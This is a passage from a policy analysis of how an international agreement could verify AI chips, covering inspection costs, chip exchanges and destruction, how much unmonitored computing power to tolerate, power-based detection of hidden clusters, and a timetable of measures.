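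The cost of inspection is a strong reason to treat small and large sites differently. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, they would cost $750,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the mid-2025 price of 100 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s could keep ten inspectors on duty at all times for about 0.2% of the price of its chips a year.

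Small clusters are also harder to find again if they disappear. According to the draft's commentary, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 are, and those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. After a move, the owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. This arrangement would suit a university better than an intelligence agency, so the draft lets inspectors use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. The commentary notes that other states may consider such exceptions unfair.

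The 120-day deadline looks realistic for the register but not for completing all the moves. If small clusters contain 5% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026, and those chips are all H100s, they would need about 3.5 gigawatts of power at their new sites. According to the commentary, states might have to build more space. Owners could keep their chips in sealed storage until it was ready, but they couldn't use them during that time.

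The commentary also describes a staged schedule in which states would declare and centralise sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to prepare for the smaller sites but also give states more time to hide chips.

Chips could also be stolen in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the fewer chips a violation requires, the easier it is to steal enough of them. Inspectors should therefore check serial numbers at both ends of each journey. They should also investigate if many holdings of just under 16 H100-equivalents appear shortly before the deadline, especially if the owners are linked.

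Some states may resist gathering their chips because that makes the chips easier to attack. According to the commentary, this is an advantage, since other states could destroy a violator's chips if it refused to stop. Its example is Iran, which agreed under the 2015 nuclear deal to run its uranium centrifuges at only two sites. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. A government that feared similar strikes might prefer monitoring at many sites, even if it had to pay for the extra inspectors.

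### What an exchange would cost

In an exchange, owners would hand in old chips and receive fewer, newer ones with verification features and the same total computing power. No suitable chips are on sale yet, so the table uses the B200 as a stand-in, priced at the earlier estimate of $37,000. It assumes that data centres draw twice the rated power of their chips, that the chips run all the time and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out new servers and networks.

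| | 1,000 H100s | 1,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1,000 | 315 |
| New chips needed | 400 | 126 |
| Price of new chips | $14.8 million | $4.7 million |
| Power draw before and after | 1.40 and 0.96 megawatts | 0.80 and 0.30 megawatts |
| Electricity saved over five years | $1.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Net cost per H100-equivalent | $13,300 | $9,300 |

Electricity savings would repay about a tenth of the price of replacing H100s and more than a third for A100s, so an exchange should start with the oldest chips still in use. The government need not pay the whole net cost, because owners would receive chips with more years of use left. Waiting would also reduce the cost, although the old chips would stay in use in the meantime. If chips continue to become 30% more cost-effective each year, the same computing power will cost less than half as much in three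 years.

Replacing all the Hopper chips sold by late 2025, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, would cost $68 billion and take 1.8 million B200s, or about eight weeks of the world's output at the sales rate estimated for 2026. Replacing a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would cost $740 billion and take 20 months of output at that rate. A complete exchange is therefore unrealistic while chips are scarce, but a limited one for small owners might cost less than inspecting or refitting their chips.

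The scheme would need rules against abuse. Owners might hand in broken chips and keep the working ones, so inspectors should test chips and base the exchange on the computing power they measure. They should still collect the broken ones, because someone might repair them. The later version of the draft suggests that governments buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. A cut-off date would stop people from buying old models just to trade them in. The parties must also destroy the old chips or keep them under supervision, since otherwise the exchange would add computing power without removing any.

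An exchange might also attract smuggled chips, because their owners would get new chips for handing them in. The United States would have to allow about 264,000 chips like the B200 into China to replace the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents there. That would reward smuggling and reverse current policy, so the US government would probably agree only if it trusted the new chips' verification features.

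### Destruction and breakout time

Destroying chips is the only one of these measures that permanently reduces the computing power available to a violator. The argument for it is that it would lengthen breakout time, the time a group would need to create a superintelligence after it started trying. The table gives a simpler measure, the time a stock of H100s would need to perform 10²⁷ operations at the rate used earlier.

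| H100s left | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years |

Destroying 90% of a stock of chips makes a training run take ten times as long. A violator with almost no chips would have to make its own, which the commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft describes as slow and conspicuous. Most AI chips use a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure if the parties dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain. Destroying chips while factories kept making them would gain much less time.

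Better algorithms would also erode the gain. The same document estimates that they have historically cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, they would offset the loss of 90% of a chip stock in about two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1). This is one reason the draft restricts AI research as well as chips.

The original draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction, and it bans the reuse of their parts without permission. If checking a chip's serial number and watching its destruction took one minute, 100 inspectors could deal with a million chips in about a month. They would also need to test a sample first, because an owner could put a valuable chip's label on a dead one. If memory or other parts from supposedly destroyed chips turned up for sale, that would be a clear sign that the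 process had failed.

### The case against destruction

According to the draft's commentary, tracking and monitoring are feasible, so the longer breakout time isn't clearly worth the loss of all AI chips. Existing chips run services that the draft would still allow. Replacing 50 million H100-equivalents at B200 prices would cost about $740 billion, not counting the lost services. The loss matters less for chips that nobody can monitor, because the draft would require their owners to switch them off anyway.

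States would also struggle to agree on how to divide the losses fairly. If the five largest American cloud companies owned 71% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies owned 5%, the same shares as at the end of 2025, a 90% cut would take about 32 million from the American companies and about 2.3 million from the Chinese ones. The Chinese companies would still have about 250,000, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in two months. If each side instead had to cut its stock to 250,000, the American companies would lose more than 99% of their computing power. Under either rule, the side that could rebuild faster would gain an advantage if the agreement collapsed.

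Countries have agreed to unequal arms cuts before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name. But chips are much easier to hide than battleships, so a similar list of serial numbers would be less reassuring.

The strongest objection to destroying chips is that some owners may keep hidden reserves. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site of that size could perform 10²⁵ operations in two weeks. This gives its owner little advantage while other states have millions of chips, but if those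 states destroyed their chips, the hidden site could become the most powerful cluster in the world. The parties should therefore not destroy working chips on a large scale until they are confident that the census has found nearly all of them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions two ways to keep chips in use while letting other parties disable or seize them later. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently, or parties could place important clusters in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. But a switch could be used for sabotage, and a state that placed its chips abroad would have to trust the host not to seize them without cause.

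## Deciding how much unmonitored computing power to accept

Some chips will stay outside any mix of updates, monitoring and recalls, so the parties have to decide how much unmonitored computing power they can tolerate. A percentage is a poor way to express this limit, because a small share of a very large stock can still be enough to train a leading model.

### What one per cent of the stock can do

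At the start of 2026, when the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents, 1% of the stock was 150,000. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves 40% of that, then in a month of 2.6 million seconds these chips perform

150,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

The same chips perform twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic, which the earlier estimates of training time assumed. The stock has also grown to roughly 50 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that is 500,000, which can perform about 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in a month. By You's estimate, OpenAI used only about 400,000 at the end of 2024.

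The next table compares these amounts with legal limits and with the training of well-known models. Most of the figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), which takes its numbers for GPT-4 and GPT-5 from Epoch AI's estimates. The times use the 8-bit rate.

| Limit or model | Operations | Time on 150,000 H100s | Time on 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
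| Ban in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 2.3 hours | 42 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 23 hours | 7 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 days | 15 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 days | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 days | 1.9 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 10 days | 3 days |
| Highest limit in the draft agreements | 10²⁷ | 3 months | 1 month |

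Nobody could actually complete a training run in a few hours, because a model has to learn in many successive steps. The short times only show how far 1% of the stock exceeds the lower limits.

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the table. You cites a trend in which the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, though data on unpublished models is scarce after early 2025. If the trend held, a leading run in late 2026 would take roughly 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about two weeks on 500,000 H100s.

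The legal limits also have different purposes. The EU and California impose duties such as safety tests and incident reports on training above their limits, so a hidden run would break a reporting rule. The draft treaty bans training above its limit, so a hidden run would be what the treaty is meant to prevent.

### From a tolerable run to a tolerable remainder

The parties can turn the sum round. Let *C* be the largest secret training run they could tolerate, *r* the useful operations a chip performs each second, and *T* the number of seconds before someone finds the chips and stops them. The largest acceptable remainder is

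*N* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *T*).

For an H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak, *r* is about 8 × 10¹⁴. The table gives *N* in H100-equivalents.

| Largest tolerable run | Stopped after 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 480 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 790 | 400 | 200 |
| 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 7,900 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 480,000 | 79,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

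If the parties can tolerate a run of 10²⁶ operations and expect to stop a violator within a year, they can accept about 4,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents. That is 0.008% of a stock of 50 million, so the agreement would have to cover more than 99.99% of the world's computing power. Public records cover far less than that. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million chips they expect to remain untraced as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

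The comparison is a little unfair, because those chips have many owners and *N* applies to chips that one violator can use together. A private company can use only the chips it holds or rents, but a government can order its companies to pool theirs. The parties should therefore compare *N* with each state's whole remainder. China's estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would count as one remainder if the government could gather them.

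### Choosing the discovery time

*T* is the least certain number in the calculation, since nobody has experience of finding hidden AI clusters under a treaty. Using an average would be a mistake, because many clusters could run for much longer. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every month and inspectors find half of all hidden clusters within six months. A quarter of the clusters would still be running after a year, and finding 95% would take 26 months. With a tolerable run of 10²⁶, planning for six months allows a remainder of 7,900, while planning for 26 months allows only 1,800. The parties should also add the time it takes to stop a violator after discovery, which could be long if the violator is a state that denies the violation.

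A violator would also want to limit the length of a training run. A very long run uses the chips and methods available on its first day, so a rival who starts later with better ones can finish with a better model. The longest run worth starting lasts 1 ÷ *g* years, where *g* is the combined yearly growth rate of chip cost-effectiveness, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At present rates, that is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow all three, to 50% a year for algorithms and 6% or less for the others, which would lengthen the limit to about two years. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses the same two years as the target for discovery.

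A treaty that slows progress therefore makes longer training runs worthwhile. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the acceptable number of unmonitored chips falls from about 106,000 H100-equivalents at a limit of four and a half months to 20,000 at two years. The four-and-a-half-month limit is too short for a hidden stock, because its owner may be unable to add money or newer chips. If only algorithms improve, becoming three times as efficient each year, the longest worthwhile run lasts 11 months. A sensible minimum for *T* is one year under a loose agreement and two years under a strict one.

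### How algorithmic progress lowers the limit

Better algorithms make a fixed amount of unmonitored computing power more capable over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale of ability. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family differ in size but share a training method, so the comparison shows how much ability extra computation adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.

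Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. The plausible range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, mostly because the estimates from the three Llama families differ widely. The draft treaty's threefold estimate, which Scher and Thiergart also use, is older.

To keep a violator below a fixed level of ability, the parties have to divide *N* by the same factor every year. The table starts from 40,000 H100-equivalents, the limit for a run of 10²⁷ operations in one year. The 1.5-fold column uses Rahman's assumption for a treaty that also restricts AI research.

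| Years from now | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 13,000 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 1,500 | 190 |
| 5 | 5,300 | 160 | 5 |

If the limit falls sixfold each year, it will drop below 16 H100s, the largest set that the draft treaty leaves unregistered, in less than four and a half years, compared with seven years if it falls threefold.

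The entries in the bottom right of the table may be unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, or 2.3-fold a year. But for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. Runs of that size are far too small to matter to a treaty, so the finding doesn't show what 16 H100s will be able to do, but it suggests that gains measured on large clusters may not fully carry over to small ones.

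The same study found that progress is very uneven. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Another change of that size could make an unmonitored remainder unacceptable within months, regardless of the average yearly rate of progress until then.

### Uses that need fewer chips than training

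The calculation so far covers only the danger from training a new model from scratch. A violator who already has a capable model, whether stolen, published or trained before the agreement, can do a lot with far fewer chips.

One such use is running many copies of a model. The Google traffic figures behind Clymer's link limit work out to about 60 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent. If a copy reads and writes at that speed while working on a task, one H100 supports one copy. A remainder of 4,000 H100s, which would need a year to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, could therefore run 4,000 copies day and night. Together they would work as many hours as about 17,000 people with 40-hour weeks. Google's average includes many small models, so a leading model might need several chips per copy, but the remainder could still run a large number of copies.

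Quick discovery also helps less when the chips are running a finished model. Stopping a training run halfway prevents most of the harm, because the run is worth little until it is nearly finished, but copies of a finished model can start a cyberattack or a research project on the first day. For these uses, the parties should set the limit by multiplying the number of copies they could tolerate by the number of chips each copy needs.

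Another use is further training of an existing model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate limit for this of 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for new models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public. At the rate used here, 16 H100s reach 10²³ operations in about three months, so the draft would let an owner keep enough unregistered chips to exceed its limit on further training in that time.

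The draft concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement has held up poorly, since AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The draft warns that if models gain this ability, an agreement will have to control their use as well as their training, with more intrusive checks. According to the commentary from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, it is much harder to verify that an existing model is doing nothing dangerous than that nobody is creating a new one. This is a good reason to leave little computing power unmonitored, because no one can check what unmonitored chips are running.

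### The case for accepting a gap

Aarne and Petrie would accept a gap in monitoring no larger than other marginal sources of computing power, and would have the agreement govern the frontier as it advances. They recognise that better algorithms will let small owners do more each year, but the same algorithms usually improve large training runs too, so they expect those with the most computing power to stay ahead.

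Baker and colleagues make a similar choice by limiting their verification methods to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. They want rules on leading models that do not intrude on smaller users. By the calculation above, 5,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, so their approach in effect tolerates secret runs somewhere below that size.

Closing the gap also has political drawbacks. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each extra measure of assurance can expose strategically valuable information, while steps to limit the exposure leave some uncertainty. Opponents of an agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand still more assurance. If the parties agree in advance on how much unmonitored computing power to tolerate, they have an answer to such demands.

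The results of Ho and colleagues can be used to roughly test the claim that small owners stay behind. In their model, someone with 1% of a leader's training computation and equally good methods would be about 0.77 units behind on their scale of ability. Leading models gain 0.55 units a year, so the small owner would be about 1.4 years behind, or between 1.0 and 1.7 years depending on the Llama family used. With a stock of chips that never grew, the small owner would still gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods and would reach the leader's present level in about two and a half years. By then, the leader would be even further ahead.

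So the lead looks real but may be short. Defenders would have to find and protect against each new danger within a year or two. According to the draft treaty, this may not always be possible, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay cheaper than defending against them, and securing critical computer systems takes time.

Aarne and Petrie also give no figure for the "marginal sources" that the remainder should match. Concentration matters too, because ten thousand H100s in one warehouse would be more dangerous than the same computing power spread across gaming cards in people's homes.

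### The case against accepting a gap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so growth in new chips does not make the old ones harmless. The draft also expects the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so a voluntary count would not reassure either of them. Because the draft aims to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence even once, an agreement that stopped only most violators would not be enough.

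The draft sets its limits well below any plausible danger threshold because nobody can say in advance how much training would produce a dangerous model. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the draft describes monitoring those as undesirable even if it were possible. Its limits therefore depend on its restrictions on research.

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is hard to justify by what a training run of that size could produce today. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took more than three times as much. A secret run at the limit becomes worrying only as training methods improve. If they became six times as efficient each year, a run at the limit could match GPT-5, which took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 2.3 years after GPT-5's release. At threefold yearly progress it would take 3.8 years, and at 1.5-fold more than ten. The low limit is therefore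 best understood as a safety margin for the next few years.

How much margin the parties need depends on whether those restrictions work. If they hold progress to 1.5-fold a year, a higher limit would be safe for a long time. If they fail completely, even 16 H100s may eventually be too many, and the draft's limit would only delay the problem. Restrictions on published research might also miss a state's secret laboratory, the violator most likely to have hidden chips as well.

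On balance, the two positions suit different agreements. If development continues under common rules, the parties can reasonably accept several thousand unmonitored H100-equivalents per state, and perhaps more while leading training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations. Aarne and Petrie's argument depends on the frontier continuing to advance, so it doesn't apply to an agreement to halt development. Such an agreement would need to keep the unmonitored total per state in the hundreds or below, and present methods of counting chips can't confirm a number that low.

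### What makes a remainder harder to use

The formula assumes that a violator can use every unmonitored chip at full efficiency. Rahman finds that training across many small sites is feasible but loses efficiency as the number of sites grows. If scattered chips did only a third as much useful work as the formula assumes, the parties could in principle accept three times as many of them. But they should not make this allowance for running finished models, because each copy needs only the chips at one site, so slow links between sites hardly matter.

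Power is a more general obstacle. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, whereas most businesses use far less electricity when they are closed. Electricity companies already look for loads of this size. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded to locate illegal cannabis farms that used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. It cut annual electricity theft by more than 80%. Older chips are easier to find because they need more power for the same work. At the rates used earlier for an exchange, A100s draw nearly twice as much power per H100-equivalent as H100s.

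Large sites are hard to hide from satellites. A single site with the 20,000 H100s needed for 10²⁷ operations in two years would draw about 32 megawatts, well above the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect.

Parshall also calculated how many random inspections the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a secret network within two years. The calculation covers about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites that use enough electricity to conceal 16 H100s, and assumes that a visit always reveals the chips. The last row of the table extends the same formula to the draft treaty's limit.

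| Secret run | Sites with 16 H100s each | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,300 | 270 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91,000 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a limit of 10²⁶ looks feasible and 10²⁵ just about possible. Random inspections alone could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴. Inspectors would need tips or purchase records to know where to look.

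Staff are one source of tips. Parshall expects each set of 16 chips to need hands-on work from a technician about once a year, so a network of 130 sites would occupy one or two people full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment and report it.

All of these obstacles would hinder a government less than a private owner. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust grid data and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A state that hid chips on its own territory could falsify that data, use a military power supply and choose loyal staff. The parties can therefore take scattered sites and power needs into account when they set limits for private owners, but should give them little or no weight when they estimate what another state could do.

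### Reviewing the limit

An amount of unmonitored computing power that is acceptable when the agreement starts may be too much two years later. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring has to start wide or widen over time, which is another reason to set a low threshold for the registry.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have a technical body revise its limits, for example by lowering the largest unregistered set of chips allowed from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. But the United States and China could each veto a change, leaving the old limit in force while algorithms went on improving. A safer agreement would lower the limit automatically, for example by a factor of three each year, and require consent to suspend the reductions. A state that wanted to keep a higher limit would then have to show that progress had slowed.

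The reviewers would need evidence of how much ability a given amount of training produces. Under the draft, some would come from testing models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Those training runs need approval and may use only approved methods, so the tests could miss an advance that a violator had kept secret. Public test scores could add an early warning. In simulations, the method of Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration, so an alarm should lead to an urgent review rather than an automatic cut.

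Aarne and Petrie would let the parties allow larger unmonitored clusters if oversight worked well or defences made certain abilities less dangerous, and tighten the limits if small clusters proved more capable than expected. At each review, the parties should recalculate *N* and compare it with the upper end of the range for each state's remainder. If the best estimate of a state's remainder is 2,000 H100-equivalents but 10,000 is plausible, the state has not met a limit of 4,000. A better census might then be the cheapest remedy, since it could show that the missing chips do not exist.

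## Combining the measures in a timetable

No single measure will bring every state below the agreed limit on unmonitored computing power. Inspectors could start counting chips within weeks of an agreement, but chips with built-in verification features are years away. The parties therefore need to decide in what order the measures take effect and how to tell if one has failed.

### The order of the measures

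Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory, no more chips can reach hidden sites. Inspectors then have to find the hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. Tracking should therefore start on the same day as the census. Few companies would have to take part, since three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. China's own chip factories would need the same oversight.

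The table assumes that production continues. The times run from the start of serious work and come from the estimates in earlier sections.

| Measure | Earliest effect | What must be finished first | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census and inspections | Weeks, with a full register after about four months | A definition of the chips to count, sellers' records and access for inspectors | Owners can't account for chips they bought, or inspectors find an unregistered cluster |
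| Firmware checks on capable chips | Six months to a year | A list of chips with the necessary security functions, and an outside review of the update | One chip's key produces replies from two places, or owners can't show inspectors the chips that stopped replying |
| Outside monitoring at large sites | Several months for the devices, up to five years for a complete system | A trial on one pod and an agreed rate of false alarms | Declared work doesn't explain the traffic or the power use |
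| Relocation of small holdings | When monitored sites have room | Monitoring and spare power at the receiving sites | Fewer chips arrive than left, or many holdings appear just below the threshold |
| New chips with built-in features | 18 months to four years | An agreed design, supervised production and a last date for selling other types | Sampled chips fail their tests, or the legacy share stops falling |

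Work on the measures can't start in the order in which they will take effect. Scher and Thiergart find that the vast majority of verification methods need years of research first. The projects they list for an early start include flexHEGs, trusted data centres, the tracking of existing chips, and new chips that can only do certain kinds of AI work, such as running finished models. Engineers should therefore begin designing the new chips at once, even though those chips will arrive last.

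Some measures that rely on people could start almost immediately, alongside the census. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, none of which needs new technology. The published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, so a secret project of that size would depend on the silence of hundreds of people. But that number may fall as AI does more of the research, and a state could also pick a small, loyal team. These measures are therefore useful mainly as a supplement to inspections.

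Owners who refused the on-site monitoring proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have to switch their chips off until outside monitoring worked. Most would probably accept on-site inspectors, because switching chips off would be expensive. At the September 2026 rent of $2.75 an hour per chip, the owner of 100,000 H100s would lose about $6.6 million a day.

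Location checks are the cheapest of the firmware measures. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 to $12.5 million a year to run, about the price of 70 to 340 B200s. The checks work only after a chip has been installed and connected to a network, so inspectors would still have to visit warehouses and follow shipments.

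Outside monitoring should begin at the largest sites because there are far fewer of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Relocation comes after monitoring in the table so that owners of small clusters can move their chips to sites that already have the equipment, and the parties can avoid fitting it in thousands of small buildings. The gateway device that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes for capturing all traffic into and out of a cluster is so far only a schematic design.

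New chips need supervision from the factory onwards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take about one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. If a state had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For 100 altered devices, the chance is only about 10%. Aarne and Petrie therefore also suggest assigning devices to buyers at random, so that a state could not count on receiving the ones it had altered.

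A sign of failure is a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses, in which the verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks at one site, ask for a temporary pause there and finally impose partial penalties. During an investigation, the site can return to an earlier measure, such as inspectors on duty around the clock. There is no such fallback if the census fails, because most of the other measures cover only the chips it has found.

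### Two illustrations

The following two cases are illustrations, not forecasts. Both start with 100 units of computing power at year 0, all of it in legacy chips. In both, updates, outside monitoring and relocation together cover 95% of legacy computing power. If year 0 is the end of 2026, one unit is about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

In the growth case, the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and every chip sold from year 2 onwards has the features the agreement needs. Legacy computing power peaks at 100 × 2.5² = 625 units. With 95% of it covered, about 31 units stay unmonitored. By year 4 the total reaches 100 × 2.5⁴ ≈ 3,906 units, so the unmonitored chips make up 0.8% of it, though they still equal 31% of the original stock.

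In the freeze case, production stops at year 0, so the total stays at 100 units. Of these, 5 (5%) remain unmonitored.

| Year | Total, growth case | Unmonitored, growth case | Total, freeze case | Unmonitored, freeze case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| 1 | 250 | 13 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 625 | 31 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| 3 | 1,563 | 31 (2%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| 4 | 3,906 | 31 (0.8%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |

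For simplicity, the table assumes 95% coverage from the start, although real coverage would begin much lower. Reaching 95% would also be harder in the growth case, where the parties would have to cover 594 units of legacy computing power instead of 95.

The growth case leaves a smaller share of computing power outside control than the freeze does, but a larger amount. After year 2, the share falls from 5% to 0.8% only because new chips enlarge the total. No more old chips are brought under control, so the 31 units left over from the first two years of growth remain. The growth case is therefore safer if the main danger is a violator overtaking the leading developers, but the freeze is safer if the danger is anyone reaching a fixed level of ability, because a violator would have about a sixth as much computing power.

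The next table changes one assumption of the growth case at a time.

| Change | Unmonitored units at year 4 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0.8% |
| Growth of 1.5 a year | 11 | 2.2% |
| Growth of 3 a year | 45 | 0.6% |
| Features arrive in year 3 | 78 | 2.0% |
| Other measures cover 90% | 63 | 1.6% |
| Other measures cover 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| A tenth of new computing power lacks the features, and nothing else covers it | 359 | 9.2% |
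| Production stops until year 2, then resumes with the features | 5 | 0.8% |

Late features and poor coverage increase both the amount of unmonitored computing power and its share of the total, while faster growth raises the amount but lowers the share. The worst outcome occurs when new chips are made without the features, for example by a country outside the agreement. By year 4, these chips would account for more than 90% of the unmonitored computing power. A two-year pause in production matches the freeze on amount and the growth case on share.

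The freeze case has fewer assumptions to vary. Coverage of 90% would leave 10 units unmonitored, and coverage of 99% would leave one. If the freeze began a year late, after another year of growth, 12.5 units would stay unmonitored. The share would still be 5%, so a negotiator who looked only at the share would miss the effect of the delay.

Coverage of 95% is too low in either case. Five units are about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and 31 units are about 16 million. The limit suggested earlier for a loose agreement was several thousand per state. The unmonitored chips would have many owners, but a single state could still hold far more than that limit.

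Rules on research or on running finished models need even better coverage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checks that would classify how chips are being used. Since running a model takes relatively few chips, these checks would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Reviewing training code could still help at lower coverage, because it would keep forbidden new methods off the monitored chips, which would probably include those in all the largest data centres.

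### Whether to retrofit now or wait for new chips

Researchers disagree about which measures deserve the most effort. Cankaya would fit existing data centres with equipment that lets each side rely on its own devices, and would put little effort into developing chips that rival states both trust. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a quick interim standard based on existing technology, but they see a trusted guarantee processor on all relevant new chips as the long-term solution.

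Baker and colleagues favour overlapping layers of verification and describe six: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They expect taps and sensors to suit the early years of an agreement, when the parties can tolerate larger errors. Security features in chips could reduce those errors later, possibly after owners have replaced millions of insecure chips.

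The choice of measures depends partly on how soon an agreement has to work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that, counting from early 2026, tamper-evident equipment retrofitted to existing hardware could be in wide use in three to eight years, and fully tamper-proof chips in six to twelve. These are one forecaster's rough figures and assume ample funding and help from chip makers. The same essay reports that work on flexHEGs has stalled for lack of money and commercial demand. An agreement that must work before 2030 would therefore have to rely on retrofits and inspectors.

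Production matters just as much. In the growth case, chips with built-in features provide 84% of all computing power by year 4, and an agreement that neglected these features would depend on fitting outside equipment to a growing stock of chips. In the freeze case there are no new chips, so a guarantee processor is useful only if technicians can add it to old ones.

Aarne and Petrie's approach to trust is similar to Cankaya's, which compares results from separate computers. They suggest a design in which each bloc supplies its own security processor and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. Doubling the processors might raise the extra cost from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the sealed enclosure, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

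Under Cankaya's plan, the owner must accept guards, cameras and inspections for as long as the agreement lasts. A government might refuse this at a military site and prefer to keep the chips in sealed enclosures, which need fewer visits. But Aarne and Petrie don't expect the first enclosures to be completely tamper-proof, so inspectors would still need to examine a random sample. A state that refuses all access can't use either approach in the near future.

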